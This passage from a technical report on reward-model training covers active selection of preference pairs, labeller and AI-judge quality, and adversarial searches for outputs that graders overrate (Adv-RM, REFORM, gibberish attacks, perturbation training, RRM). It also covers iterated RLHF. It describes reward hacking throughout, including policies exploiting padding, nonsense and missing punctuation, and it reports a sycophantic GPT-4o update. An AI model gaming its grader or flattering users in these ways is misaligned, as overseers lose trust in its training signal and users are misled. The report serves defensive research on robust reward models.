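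The table gives gains over the untrained starting model. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2, or 0.008 in fine-tuning, as insignificant. The third column averages the RewardBench 2 gains across four prompt collections, including the main one. The last two columns show the judge's mean scores, out of 5, for the responses in the main dataset.

| Selection rule | RewardBench 2 | Average, four collections | Fine-tuning | Chosen response | Rejected response |
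|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.28 | 0.046 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.29 | 0.016 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson | 0.224 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.31 | 0.127 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.32 | 0.120 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 0.318 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Same two models every time | 0.100 | 0.12 | 0.137 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as intended, but comparisons between two excellent responses made a poor dataset. DRTS and DeltaUCB chose pairs with quality gaps almost as wide as those between the best and worst of all 30 responses, but needed judgements on only two responses instead of 30. Their advantage depends on a pool of models of uneven quality. Restricting DRTS to the 15 largest models cut the fine-tuning gain from 0.112 to 0.017, whereas using the five largest and five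 smallest gave a gain of 0.090.

The method in the last row pairs a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family and always labels the larger model's answer as better. It needs no judge, and it produced the best fine-tuning result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the poor reward model on a lack of variety. The reward model may have just learned the larger model's style, which wouldn't help it grade responses from other models.

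The evidence is much stronger for fine-tuning than for reward models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. This result is the basis for the claim that the method needs only a sixth of the data. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, which is about a third fewer labels.

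Even the reward-model gains in the table may be too high. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, compared with 0.278 for the single run with random pairs. They had also tuned the active rules' settings on RewardBench 2 itself, and random selection has no such settings. Still, DeltaUCB beat random pairs on all four prompt collections, by 0.023 to 0.061, and DRTS beat them on three. The fine-tuning gains held up better, averaging 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB over the five seeds. But with SimPO, an alternative to DPO, DRTS gained only slightly more than random pairs, 0.181 compared with 0.166.

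The ensemble also benefited from earlier training, because its heads sat on top of a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series already trained on millions of preference pairs. Melikidze and colleagues present their method as especially useful for specialist subjects and less common languages, where labels are expensive. Someone building a reward model in these areas may have no comparable model to start from, so the saving could be smaller.

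### Mistakes that the grader is sure of

All of these rules rely on the grader to indicate where it might be wrong. To test how well an ensemble does this, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could calculate other graders' errors exactly. An ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. The graders' probabilities were well calibrated on average, so even a well-calibrated grader's uncertainty may not show which individual predictions are likely to be wrong.

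Suppose a prompt has a sound answer worth 1.5 points, a padded answer worth 1 and a poor answer worth −1. Every member of the ensemble scores the sound and poor answers correctly but overrates padding by 2 points, so they all give the padded answer a 3.

- InfoMax finds no disagreement and moves on to other prompts.
- DRTS and DeltaUCB pair the padded answer with the poor one. The labeller correctly prefers the padded answer, as the grader predicted with 98% confidence, and the loss is only 0.02.
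- Double Thompson sampling pairs the padded answer with the sound one. The grader gives the padded answer an 82% chance, the labeller prefers the sound one, and the loss is 1.70.

Only one rule exposes this fault, and it produced one of the worst datasets on average. This is another reason to reserve some labels for comparisons among the responses the grader ranks highest, even when most of the budget goes to pairs with wide gaps.

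A more direct approach is to select pairs based on the grader's observed errors. The builder has careful labellers verify a modest set of pairs and checks the grader against their labels. The builder then searches the unlabelled pool for pairs that resemble the ones the grader got wrong, sends those to the labellers, retrains the grader, and repeats the process.

In the running example, about four of 2,000 verified pairs would contain a padded answer. Suppose the grader gets three of them wrong, the builder retrieves the 50 most similar pairs for each, and half of those 150 pairs contain padding. That gives 75 useful pairs, while 150 random pairs would contain 0.3 on average. This method requires at least one padded example to start from, and a set of 500 verified pairs has a 37% chance of containing none.

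This treatment is best kept for errors the grader made confidently, especially when they share a feature. A grader with 75% accuracy gets 500 of the 2,000 pairs wrong, and many of those will be close calls on which raters differ. If the grader gives its preferred answer a 95% chance of being the better one in each of 400 pairs, we would expect it to get about 20 wrong. If 15 of those 20 involve the same kind of answer, that suggests the grader systematically misjudges such answers.

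*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows that a small amount of human checking can be enough to build a strong preference dataset when language models do most of the labelling. In its two-stage pipeline, human supervision maintained quality, while model judges guided by the human decisions labelled pairs at scale. This produced 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. The developers trained eight reward models on this collection, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model outscored the best existing 70-billion-parameter model on average, and the largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used. They also report that the curated collection outperformed every existing preference mixture they tried. The benchmark rankings alone can't separate the effect of careful selection from that of volume, and they are weak evidence of how the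 graders behave under strong optimisation.

### Experts, crowd workers, users and AI judges

The value of a label also depends on who gives it. Crowd workers can supply many labels, but they may adopt shortcuts. In the earlier summarisation project, labellers liked copied text. Gleave and Irving recall that the researchers blamed time pressure, because copying was a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The project collected 60,000 comparisons, and fewer comparisons with more time for each might have produced a better dataset. The savings from active selection could be most useful for giving labellers that extra time.

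Experts can catch mistakes that crowd workers miss, but they are scarce, and even they may be unable to judge an output by reading it. *Cognitive Science*, another part of the UK AISI's research agenda, gives the example of people who can't tell from reading code whether it will run. Letting labellers run the code would probably help more than recruiting better-qualified readers.

Users judge answers to their own questions, so they know best whether an answer met their needs, but their ratings also reflect how the answer made them feel. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. That May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal,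 which had been holding this behaviour in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

AI judges are fast and consistent, but small changes in how their scores are calculated can affect the results. Melikidze and colleagues had their judge rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They calculated each score by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If it assigns 60% to a 5 and 40% to a 4, the score is 4.6. This eliminated ties, which affected 14.7% of pairs when they used the number the judge wrote. It also raised the judge's agreement with human verdicts on one benchmark from 60.4%, when they used only the most likely number, to 62.7%.

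Asking the judge to reason before scoring made it less accurate. On pairs with a known preferred response, it scored that response higher 73.5% of the time with reasoning and 76.7% without. For 88% of prompts, the reasoning judge put all of its probability on a single number for every rating, which removed the fine distinctions between good answers.

An AI judge's average accuracy also hides large differences between subjects. On RewardBench 2, the judge used in ActiveUltraFeedback scored 0.93 for safety but only 0.37 for following precise instructions, where a smaller Llama model scored 0.44. ActiveUltraFeedback tested three judges, and using the best one for each of the benchmark's six categories would have raised the average from 0.744 to about 0.77. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the same data to choose the judges and to test them.

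Benchmark accuracy isn't enough to identify a good labeller, either. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model scored 0.839 on the same test, well above any of the judges. But when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores as labels in early experiments, the resulting policies were significantly worse, so they kept the less accurate judge.

### Sending difficult cases to a stronger judge

A builder can have a cheap labeller handle most pairs and pass the doubtful ones to a more accurate labeller. Suppose the cheap labeller labels 10,000 pairs and gets 90% of the 8,000 easy ones and 60% of the 2,000 hard ones right. It makes 1,600 mistakes. If an expert who is right on 85% of hard pairs relabels all 2,000 of them, that removes 500 mistakes and leaves 1,100. Having the expert relabel 2,000 randomly chosen pairs instead would remove only about 180, even if the expert were right on 95% of the easy ones.

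This requires a reliable sign of difficulty. The sign could be that a judge spreads its probability between two scores, or that its verdict changes when the responses swap places. The reasoning judge in ActiveUltraFeedback would be a poor choice because it was almost always certain. No such sign will catch a judge's confident mistakes. If the judge reliably prefers padded answers, none of the pairs with padding will reach the expert. The expert should therefore also see some pairs the judge was sure about, chosen partly at random and partly for features the builder suspects of misleading the judge.

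### When the hardest cases have the worst labels

Cases that are hard for a grader, such as close comparisons, long proofs and answers in unfamiliar fields, are often hard for human labellers too, so a rule that selects difficult cases may also select bad labels. Gleave and Irving think this is why uncertainty sampling failed in their experiment, since real disagreement about the labels varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty due to the grader's lack of knowledge.

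A builder can measure the problem by having two people independently label a few hundred selected pairs and a few hundred random ones. Suppose they agree on 72% of the random pairs but only 52% of the selected ones. If the pairs within each group are about equally difficult, a single label matches the majority view 83% of the time on random pairs and 60% on selected ones. The builder would need about 25 labels for each selected pair to reach 85% reliability. Because it needs so many labels, a selected pair would have to be far more informative than a random one to be worth choosing.

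Extra labels also don't remove a bias that raters share. If the bias makes each rater correct 40% of the time, the majority vote of 25 raters will be wrong in 85% of cases. AISI lists possible sources of such bias, including limited attention, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. It also notes that people often judge an expert's trustworthiness by tone and confidence, which a policy can learn to imitate.

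AISI proposes giving more weight to labels from raters who say they are sure. If raters are independent, the ideal weight for a label is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. For a rater who is right 90% of the time when sure and 60% when guessing, one sure answer should count as much as 5.4 guesses. This works only if raters know when they are likely to be right, and a persuasive but wrong answer may leave them both sure and mistaken. AISI also asks whether raters would do better with more time, discussion or help from an AI system, though they might ignore the AI's help or follow it too readily. It presents these as open research questions, so a builder should test any of these methods on pairs with known answers before adopting it.

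How to handle a hard comparison depends on why it is hard. If competent raters split evenly because their tastes differ, the builder can record the split as a probability and stop buying labels for that pair. If raters lack time or information, giving them more time or a tool for checking claims will help more than adding raters. Dropping every hard pair would make the dataset look cleaner, but the grader trained on it would still have to score outputs like those, and the policy might learn to produce more of them.

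## Searching for outputs that the grader overrates

Careful selection can't find a fault that has no example in the pool, and a million ordinary samples will usually miss a fault that occurs once in ten million outputs. To find such a fault before the policy learns to exploit it, a builder has to generate outputs designed to fool the grader.

Sampling strange text at random isn't enough to find the outputs a grader overrates. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random sequences of 2,048 tokens scored −3.4 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and none beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce high-scoring gibberish, guided only by the grader's scores. At first about 1% of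 its outputs beat GPT-5's answers. By the end all 800 test outputs did, with an average score of 43.8. Reinforcement learning can find what random sampling misses because when one output scores slightly better than the rest, training makes similar outputs more common, and some of those score even higher.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues used no KL penalty, which makes gibberish easier to reach. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.01, a lead of 26 points over GPT-5 would offset the penalty on about 2,600 nats of divergence, or 1.3 nats per token. Most gibberish is much less likely under a language model than that would allow, although repetition makes it more likely. Builders therefore also need searches that stay closer to what a policy might write.

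### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second grader to guide the search. Their method, Adv-RM, comes from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. One round works as follows:

1. Take the grader under test, the *target*, and a second grader. Rescale the scores of each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Starting from the reference policy, use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy that seeks high scores from the target and low scores from the second grader.
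3. Keep the responses that the target scores above its average for the prompt and on which the two graders disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response that the target scores above average. Label the ordinary response as better, without asking anyone.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
6. Search again, with the new reward model as the target.

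The adversarial policy's reward in step 2 is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise.

R₁ is the target's score, R₂ the second grader's score, and T(x) the target's average score for the reference policy's responses to prompt x. The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The filter in step 3 requires R₁ − λR₂ to be at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. About 2.5% of ordinary responses would pass if these differences were normally distributed.

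The weight λ, which Bukharin and colleagues set between 8 and 12, steers the search towards bad responses rather than ones the graders merely disagree on. Suppose the first and second graders score one response 3 and 1, and another 1 and −1. They differ by two points on both, but the second grader rates the first response as good. With λ at 10, the first response gets 3 − 10 × 1 = −7 and the second gets 1 − 10 × (−1) = 11. When the researchers weighted the graders equally, the success rate on their stricter test fell from 93% to 16%. Removing the filter instead lowered it to 73%, and removing the threshold lowered it to zero.

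### What the search found

The synthetic experiment followed the gold-reward design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels. The two graders were 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data in different orders. An attack succeeded if the target grader preferred the adversarial response while the gold model preferred the alternative. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, and an attack that replaced words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8%. A stricter test required an above-average score from the target grader and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM still succeeded on every prompt, while word substitution succeeded on none.

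Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal duration. Only 7.6% of its responses passed the looser test, because many were still good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds severe failures much more efficiently than ordinary optimisation does, but an ordinary policy might never produce them.

The researchers next attacked three leading reward models of the time. Four people judged 50 examples for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The table also gives success rates according to two language-model judges, which may themselves overrate the outputs of some attacks.

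| Target | Adv-RM: people | Adv-RM: DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM: Llama 405B | Word substitution: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper summarises these results as success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the result for the largest model. Each grader had a different weakness. The Skywork model rewarded responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

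To test whether training on such examples helps, the researchers built 8-billion-parameter reward models from human preference data and optimised policies against them. With Adv-RM, policies stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic setting, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could continue longer before reward hacking began. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, a change too small to predict the difference in policy training.

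After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples' lack of variety. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as much as ordinary training. Each round takes about as much compute as training a reward model and a policy from scratch.

### Disagreement as a penalty

Some developers subtract an ensemble's disagreement from its average score during policy training because they assume that disagreement signals poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption with two graders, using a gold model's reward as the measure of quality. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with it on adversarial ones (−0.70).

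Penalizing every response for grader disagreement would therefore mostly add noise early in training, when the policy still writes ordinary text. Suppose two good answers have average scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the graders' disagreement is 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Subtracting the disagreement gives 0.5 and 0.7, which reverses their order. The penalty becomes more informative once the policy begins to write unusual text. A builder could apply it only when disagreement exceeds a threshold, such as the one Adv-RM uses to filter its examples, but Bukharin and colleagues tested only a continuous penalty.

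The −0.70 correlation may also overstate how well disagreement works as a warning. The search selected responses that the second grader scored low, and that grader had learned from the gold model's labels, so part of the correlation comes from how the sample was chosen.

### REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without a second grader. They use their method, REFORM, to look for both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores.

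To produce a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy trained to follow the preferences in the dataset. At each step, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The grader scores the partial response with each token added, and REFORM picks the token that gives the lowest score. An extra term is meant to keep the text fluent. To produce a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks the tokens that raise the score. Reward models learn from complete responses, and Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that using them to score partial ones is imperfect in theory.

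In one of their examples, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2. The two original answers, which both described ways to carry out the attack, scored 3.3 and 2.1. Training on that original pair couldn't have taught the grader that a refusal was better, because neither answer refused.

REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work by Pathmanathan and colleagues found that such pairs strongly influence reward models. Their low loss also means their labels may be more reliable than average. The method keeps an altered good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and an altered bad response only if it scores above the original good one. It then adds the corrected pairs to the original data and retrains the grader.

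The experiments used two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails. REFORM increased the first from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the second from 73,907 to 81,297. Both grew by 10%, or two new pairs for every one selected, which would be expected if the filter rejected nothing. That is surprising, because the search often failed to produce bad responses with high scores. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens produced more of these responses, but made the text less readable.

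Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by having a language model pad the test responses, or capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words in them. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of REFORM's graders less than that of ordinary graders, though results for capitalisation were weaker. Accuracy on the unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second, which amounts to three and about nine of 512 test pairs. Policies trained against REFORM's graders were about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

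How the new pairs are used in training matters much more. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails grader on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, barely above chance, and extra regularisation raised it only to 52.3%. REFORM and Adv-RM avoid this drop by retraining on the original and adversarial data together.

### Perturbations designed by hand

A simpler approach is to damage existing responses in ways that should never raise their scores. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this by editing characters and words, swapping tokens or inserting unrelated sentences. Training then penalizes the reward model whenever a damaged response outscores the original. Nobody has to judge the damaged responses, because they are almost certainly no better than the originals.

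The researchers then tested whether protection against one kind of damage extends to others. In the first three attacks below, a search edits a rejected response until the response outscores the chosen one or the search reaches 512 steps. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives success rates, so lower is better.

| Added training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
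|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined version used every method except paraphrasing, plus small changes to the embeddings. It was the most robust overall, but the swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time. Finding them took 83 steps on average instead of 49.

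Policies trained against the combined reward models also did slightly better. At the weaker KL penalty and medium training strength, a language-model judge preferred them in 46.3% of comparisons and the ordinary policies in 42.6%. At high strength, they were still better, even though the combined reward model had a higher held-out loss than the ordinary one.

All of these methods require someone to think of the damage first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* points out that misleading features vary so much that a builder can't always know which ones cause harm. Its method instead has a language model identify the qualities that should matter, then degrades good answers and improves bad ones along those qualities.

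### RRM

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, take all their new responses from the dataset itself. If 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a grader can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, without reading the prompt. RRM, short for robust reward model, makes such shortcuts less useful by showing the grader responses to other prompts. For each new pair, it sets the label by one of three rules:

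- If both responses were written for the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one was written for the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither was, the result is a tie.

Combining one preference pair with two pairs from other prompts gives six responses. These form 15 pairs for the original prompt, of which one is the original, eight have a single on-topic response, and six are ties because both responses are off topic. A long answer with bold headings may win on its own prompt, but it loses to on-topic answers on other prompts and ties with a short, plain answer when both are off topic.

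Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for response length, policies trained with DPO on the new grader's preferences won 52.5% of comparisons, while those trained on the ordinary grader's preferences won 33.5%. These gains are larger than those from Tamber and colleagues' perturbations, though the two experiments used different models, training methods and tests.

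RRM can't create faults missing from the data, and its off-topic answers may be too easy to reject. When Bukharin and colleagues used such answers as attacks in their synthetic setting, none succeeded against the target. RRM still performed well in their policy training, though training with Adv-RM was more stable. This suggests that the ties and extra off-topic comparisons help even when the grader already ranks the responses correctly.

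RRM also needs a lot of data. Pathmanathan and Huang's RRM dataset was eight times the size of the original, while their REFORM dataset was 1.1 times the size. REFORM was also more robust on average to their four changes. Since RRM removes shortcuts that don't depend on the prompt and Adv-RM searches for specific failures, a builder can use both.

### Are the rejected responses really worse?

Adv-RM relies on graders' scores to label its adversarial responses as worse. In tests on the two Nemotron reward models, people did not confirm 17% of the method's claimed successes on one model and 21% on the other. At those rates, about 170 to 210 of every 1,000 training pairs would have doubtful labels. The policy-training experiments used different graders, so the true error rate there could be higher or lower.

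A builder can ask people to check a random sample before adding the pairs. If they find no errors in 100 pairs, the error rate is probably below 3%. Since about 1,000 examples were enough, people could also check all of them, which would take 83 hours at five minutes each, the estimate Gleave and Irving used for summaries. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest a round of human labelling to make REFORM's pairs more reliable.

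Where a reference answer exists, a program can do some of the checking. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct steps in mathematical solutions while a process verifier learns to spot the errors, a method related to prover-verifier training. To judge whether an altered step is wrong, a program compares it with the reference solution on similarity, names, numbers and the order of logical operations. The generator scores 1 if the step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. Solvers guided by the resulting verifier were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the best competing verifier. The program can misjudge a step, for example a valid one that uses a different method from the reference solution.

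### Faults that both graders share

Suppose the target and the second grader both score a sound answer 1.5 and a padded one 3, although the padded answer deserves only 1. With λ at 10, the adversarial policy receives a reward of −13.5 for the sound answer and −27 for the padded one, so Adv-RM steers it away from an answer that both graders overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the graders wrongly rate highly.

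Even if the second grader scored the padded answer correctly, the search might not select it. The padded answer would get 3 − 10 = −7, while nonsense that scored 1 with the target and −3 with the second grader would get 31. The search therefore favours outputs that the second grader scores very low, whereas a policy under a KL penalty may be more likely to find mild faults such as padding. One remedy is to run a separate search restricted to fluent, relevant answers.

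The second grader should differ from the target in its training data, labellers and base model, and ideally it should have tools the target lacks, such as a way to open cited references. Adv-RM's attacks on one Nemotron reward model didn't work on the other, which suggests some faults are specific to one grader.

Searching without a second grader solves only part of the problem, because REFORM still relies on the original preferences to determine which responses are bad. If the labellers liked padding, the policy trained on reversed preferences would avoid it, and the search would be unlikely to produce padded answers labelled as bad. Comparing scores cannot reveal a fault that all the graders share, so human reviewers should spend some of their time checking outputs that every grader rates highly.

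### When the search finds nothing

Adv-RM's failure after two rounds shows that the new grader resists this search within the budget it had, but the grader could still have serious faults. Tamber and colleagues note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's graders against standard attacks. In their own experiments, a smaller search budget could make a grader look more robust than it was. Their main attacks tried 256 candidates per step, or up to 131,072 in total for each response.

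Limiting response length can also hide a fault in the grader. In one of the attacks by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, the average score stayed below GPT-5's for the first 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 when they scored all 2,048. A search limited to 1,500 tokens would have missed the failure. They ran two versions of their attack on each of two graders, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, and the outputs outscored GPT-5's answers between 93% and 100% of the time.

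One safeguard is to train against some kinds of search and reserve at least one other kind for testing. A builder who trains on Adv-RM's examples could test the new grader with token swaps, REFORM's guided decoding and a search for gibberish. A report of a failed search should state the number of attempts, the length limit, the starting policy and the second grader, because changing any of these could reverse the result.

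### Good answers that look unusual

In Adv-RM's new pairs, the rejected response is always unusual and the chosen one is always ordinary. A grader could fit these pairs by learning to give low scores to anything unusual. If it learns to penalise missing punctuation, it might mark down a poem that omits punctuation on purpose. If it learns to penalise repeating the prompt, it might reject a correct response when the user asked it to repeat a sentence.

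The slight rise in Adv-RM's RewardBench accuracy can't rule this out, because such cases may be rare in the benchmark. RRM's second rule carries a similar risk, since an off-topic answer isn't always worse than a harmful or badly mistaken one that addresses the prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that the rejected on-topic answers are still acceptable.

Builders can correct this by including good answers with the same surface feature. For every ten unpunctuated bad answers, for example, they could add a few pairs in which an unpunctuated poem beats a weaker one with normal punctuation. REFORM similarly adds good responses that the grader had underrated. Juneja and colleagues use correct steps for half of the verifier's training examples and draw the rest from current and past versions of the generator, so that the verifier can still detect earlier kinds of error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking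 in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) repeatedly adds penalties during policy training and instructs the model proposing them to return an empty list rather than penalise genuine quality.

A builder can measure overcorrection by collecting perhaps 200 unusual answers that careful readers consider good and pairing each with an ordinary answer they consider worse. If the old grader ranks 150 of these pairs correctly and the new one only 120, the adversarial examples have probably taught the new grader to penalize the unusual style. Adding contrasting pairs would then be better than another round of search.

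## Collecting new data as the policy changes

A builder who searches for overrated outputs has to guess what the policy will eventually write. Once training has begun there is less need to guess, because the policy's own outputs move towards whatever the grader overrates. Builders can take advantage of this by collecting data in rounds:

1. Optimise the policy against the current grader for a limited time.
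2. Sample responses from the new policy.
3. Have people or a trusted judge label pairs that contain those responses.
4. Retrain the grader, usually on the old and new labels together.
5. Resume training, either from the current policy or from the reference policy.

In the running example, 10,000 responses from the reference policy contain about 10 padded answers, while 10,000 outputs selected by best-of-256 contain about 2,260. But a comparison teaches the grader how to value padding only if one response is padded and the other isn't. The table shows what 5,000 random pairs would contain.

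| Source of the responses | Padded answers | Pairs with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10 | 10 |
| Best-of-256 | 2,260 | 1,750 |
| Optimal policy at β = 0.2 | 9,570 | 410 |
| One from that policy, one from the reference | 4,790 | 4,780 |

When 96% of a policy's outputs are padded, most pairs contain two padded answers, so comparing them does little to teach the reward model that padding is a fault. A builder can avoid this by sampling earlier in training, before padding becomes so common, or by pairing each new response with one from an earlier version of the policy.

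One round may not be enough, because correcting one fault can make another more common. Suppose the grader also overrates a second fault by 2 points, and this fault occurs in one of every 100,000 reference outputs. With β at 0.2, the fault appears in about 1% of the optimised policy's outputs while the grader still rewards padding. Once the grader scores padding correctly, that share rises to 18%.

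Christiano and colleagues saw the need for fresh labels in 2017. When they collected all their comparisons for the game Pong at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits the first use of iterated RLHF to Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, though Stiennon and colleagues had already alternated between labelling and retraining in 2020. Anthropic's researchers wanted to correct a reward model that was unreliable at high scores, where it had little data. Meta also gathered comparisons in successive batches for its Llama 2 chat models, using recent versions of the models to write the responses.

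### Iterated RLHF in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues ran the full loop four times, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the newest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a new reward model on the labels, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (a coefficient of 0.0001), so policies could move more than 200 nats from the reference. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

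They varied three parts of the loop:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Newest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward | Newest reward model, mean or minimum of all models' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Reference policy, newest policy, or a blend of earlier weights | The reference policy was most reliable |

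With the first round's reward model, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the reference policy, the fourth round's gold score stayed positive at those distances however the data were combined, even if the reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs. The first reward model also trained on 1,000 pairs, so the improvement is good evidence that responses from a trained policy are more useful than the same number from the reference policy.

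The advantage of keeping all the data is harder to interpret, because by the fourth round this version had 4,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the extra data could explain much of the gain. The main comparisons don't include a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the reference policy, which would show how much a builder could gain by buying more labels at the start.

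Combining reward models was more useful at the larger size, 160 million parameters. By the fourth round, taking the mean or minimum score across rounds worked nearly as well as training on all the data. Both methods reduce the compute needed to train reward models, but scoring takes more compute because every past reward model has to run during policy training.

Continuing from the newest policy worked badly. These policies overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the outputs too uniform for further training to find better ones. Starting from a blend of the last policy's weights and the weights that policy had started from gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

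For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four. Average scores also showed only part of the problem. The full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores first converged as the policy trained, then moved apart again at high KL divergence. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first.

### Which new outputs to label

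A round of optimisation produces far more outputs than anyone can label. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) select a quarter of them in two steps. They first keep the half on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, then keep the half of those with the most influence on the policy. They estimate an output's influence by comparing the direction in which training on it would move the policy's weights with the direction that would improve the policy's results on validation examples.

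GPT-4 or a person then rates each selected output from 1 to 5. Each ensemble member scores on its own scale, so the method converts the ratings to that scale by rank. An output rated 2 gets the score at that member's 40th percentile, and an output rated 5 gets that member's highest score. The members train to reproduce these scores, and the policy trains again on the refined ensemble. Human ratings matched GPT-4's for 84% to 90% of outputs, depending on the rating, so the researchers used GPT-4 for most experiments. They report that the method produced better policies than existing methods did, without new human preference data.

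Like other rules based on disagreement, the first step tends to miss faults that every member shares, such as overrating padding. A builder who uses this method should also label a random sample of the policy's outputs.

A grader trained only on labels for the policy's current outputs may misjudge its later ones. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this problem in continuous control tasks, such as simulated movement, in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward model learns from labelled comparisons stored in a *preference buffer*. They argue that earlier work focused on choosing informative comparisons and neglected how much of the relevant behaviour the buffer covers.

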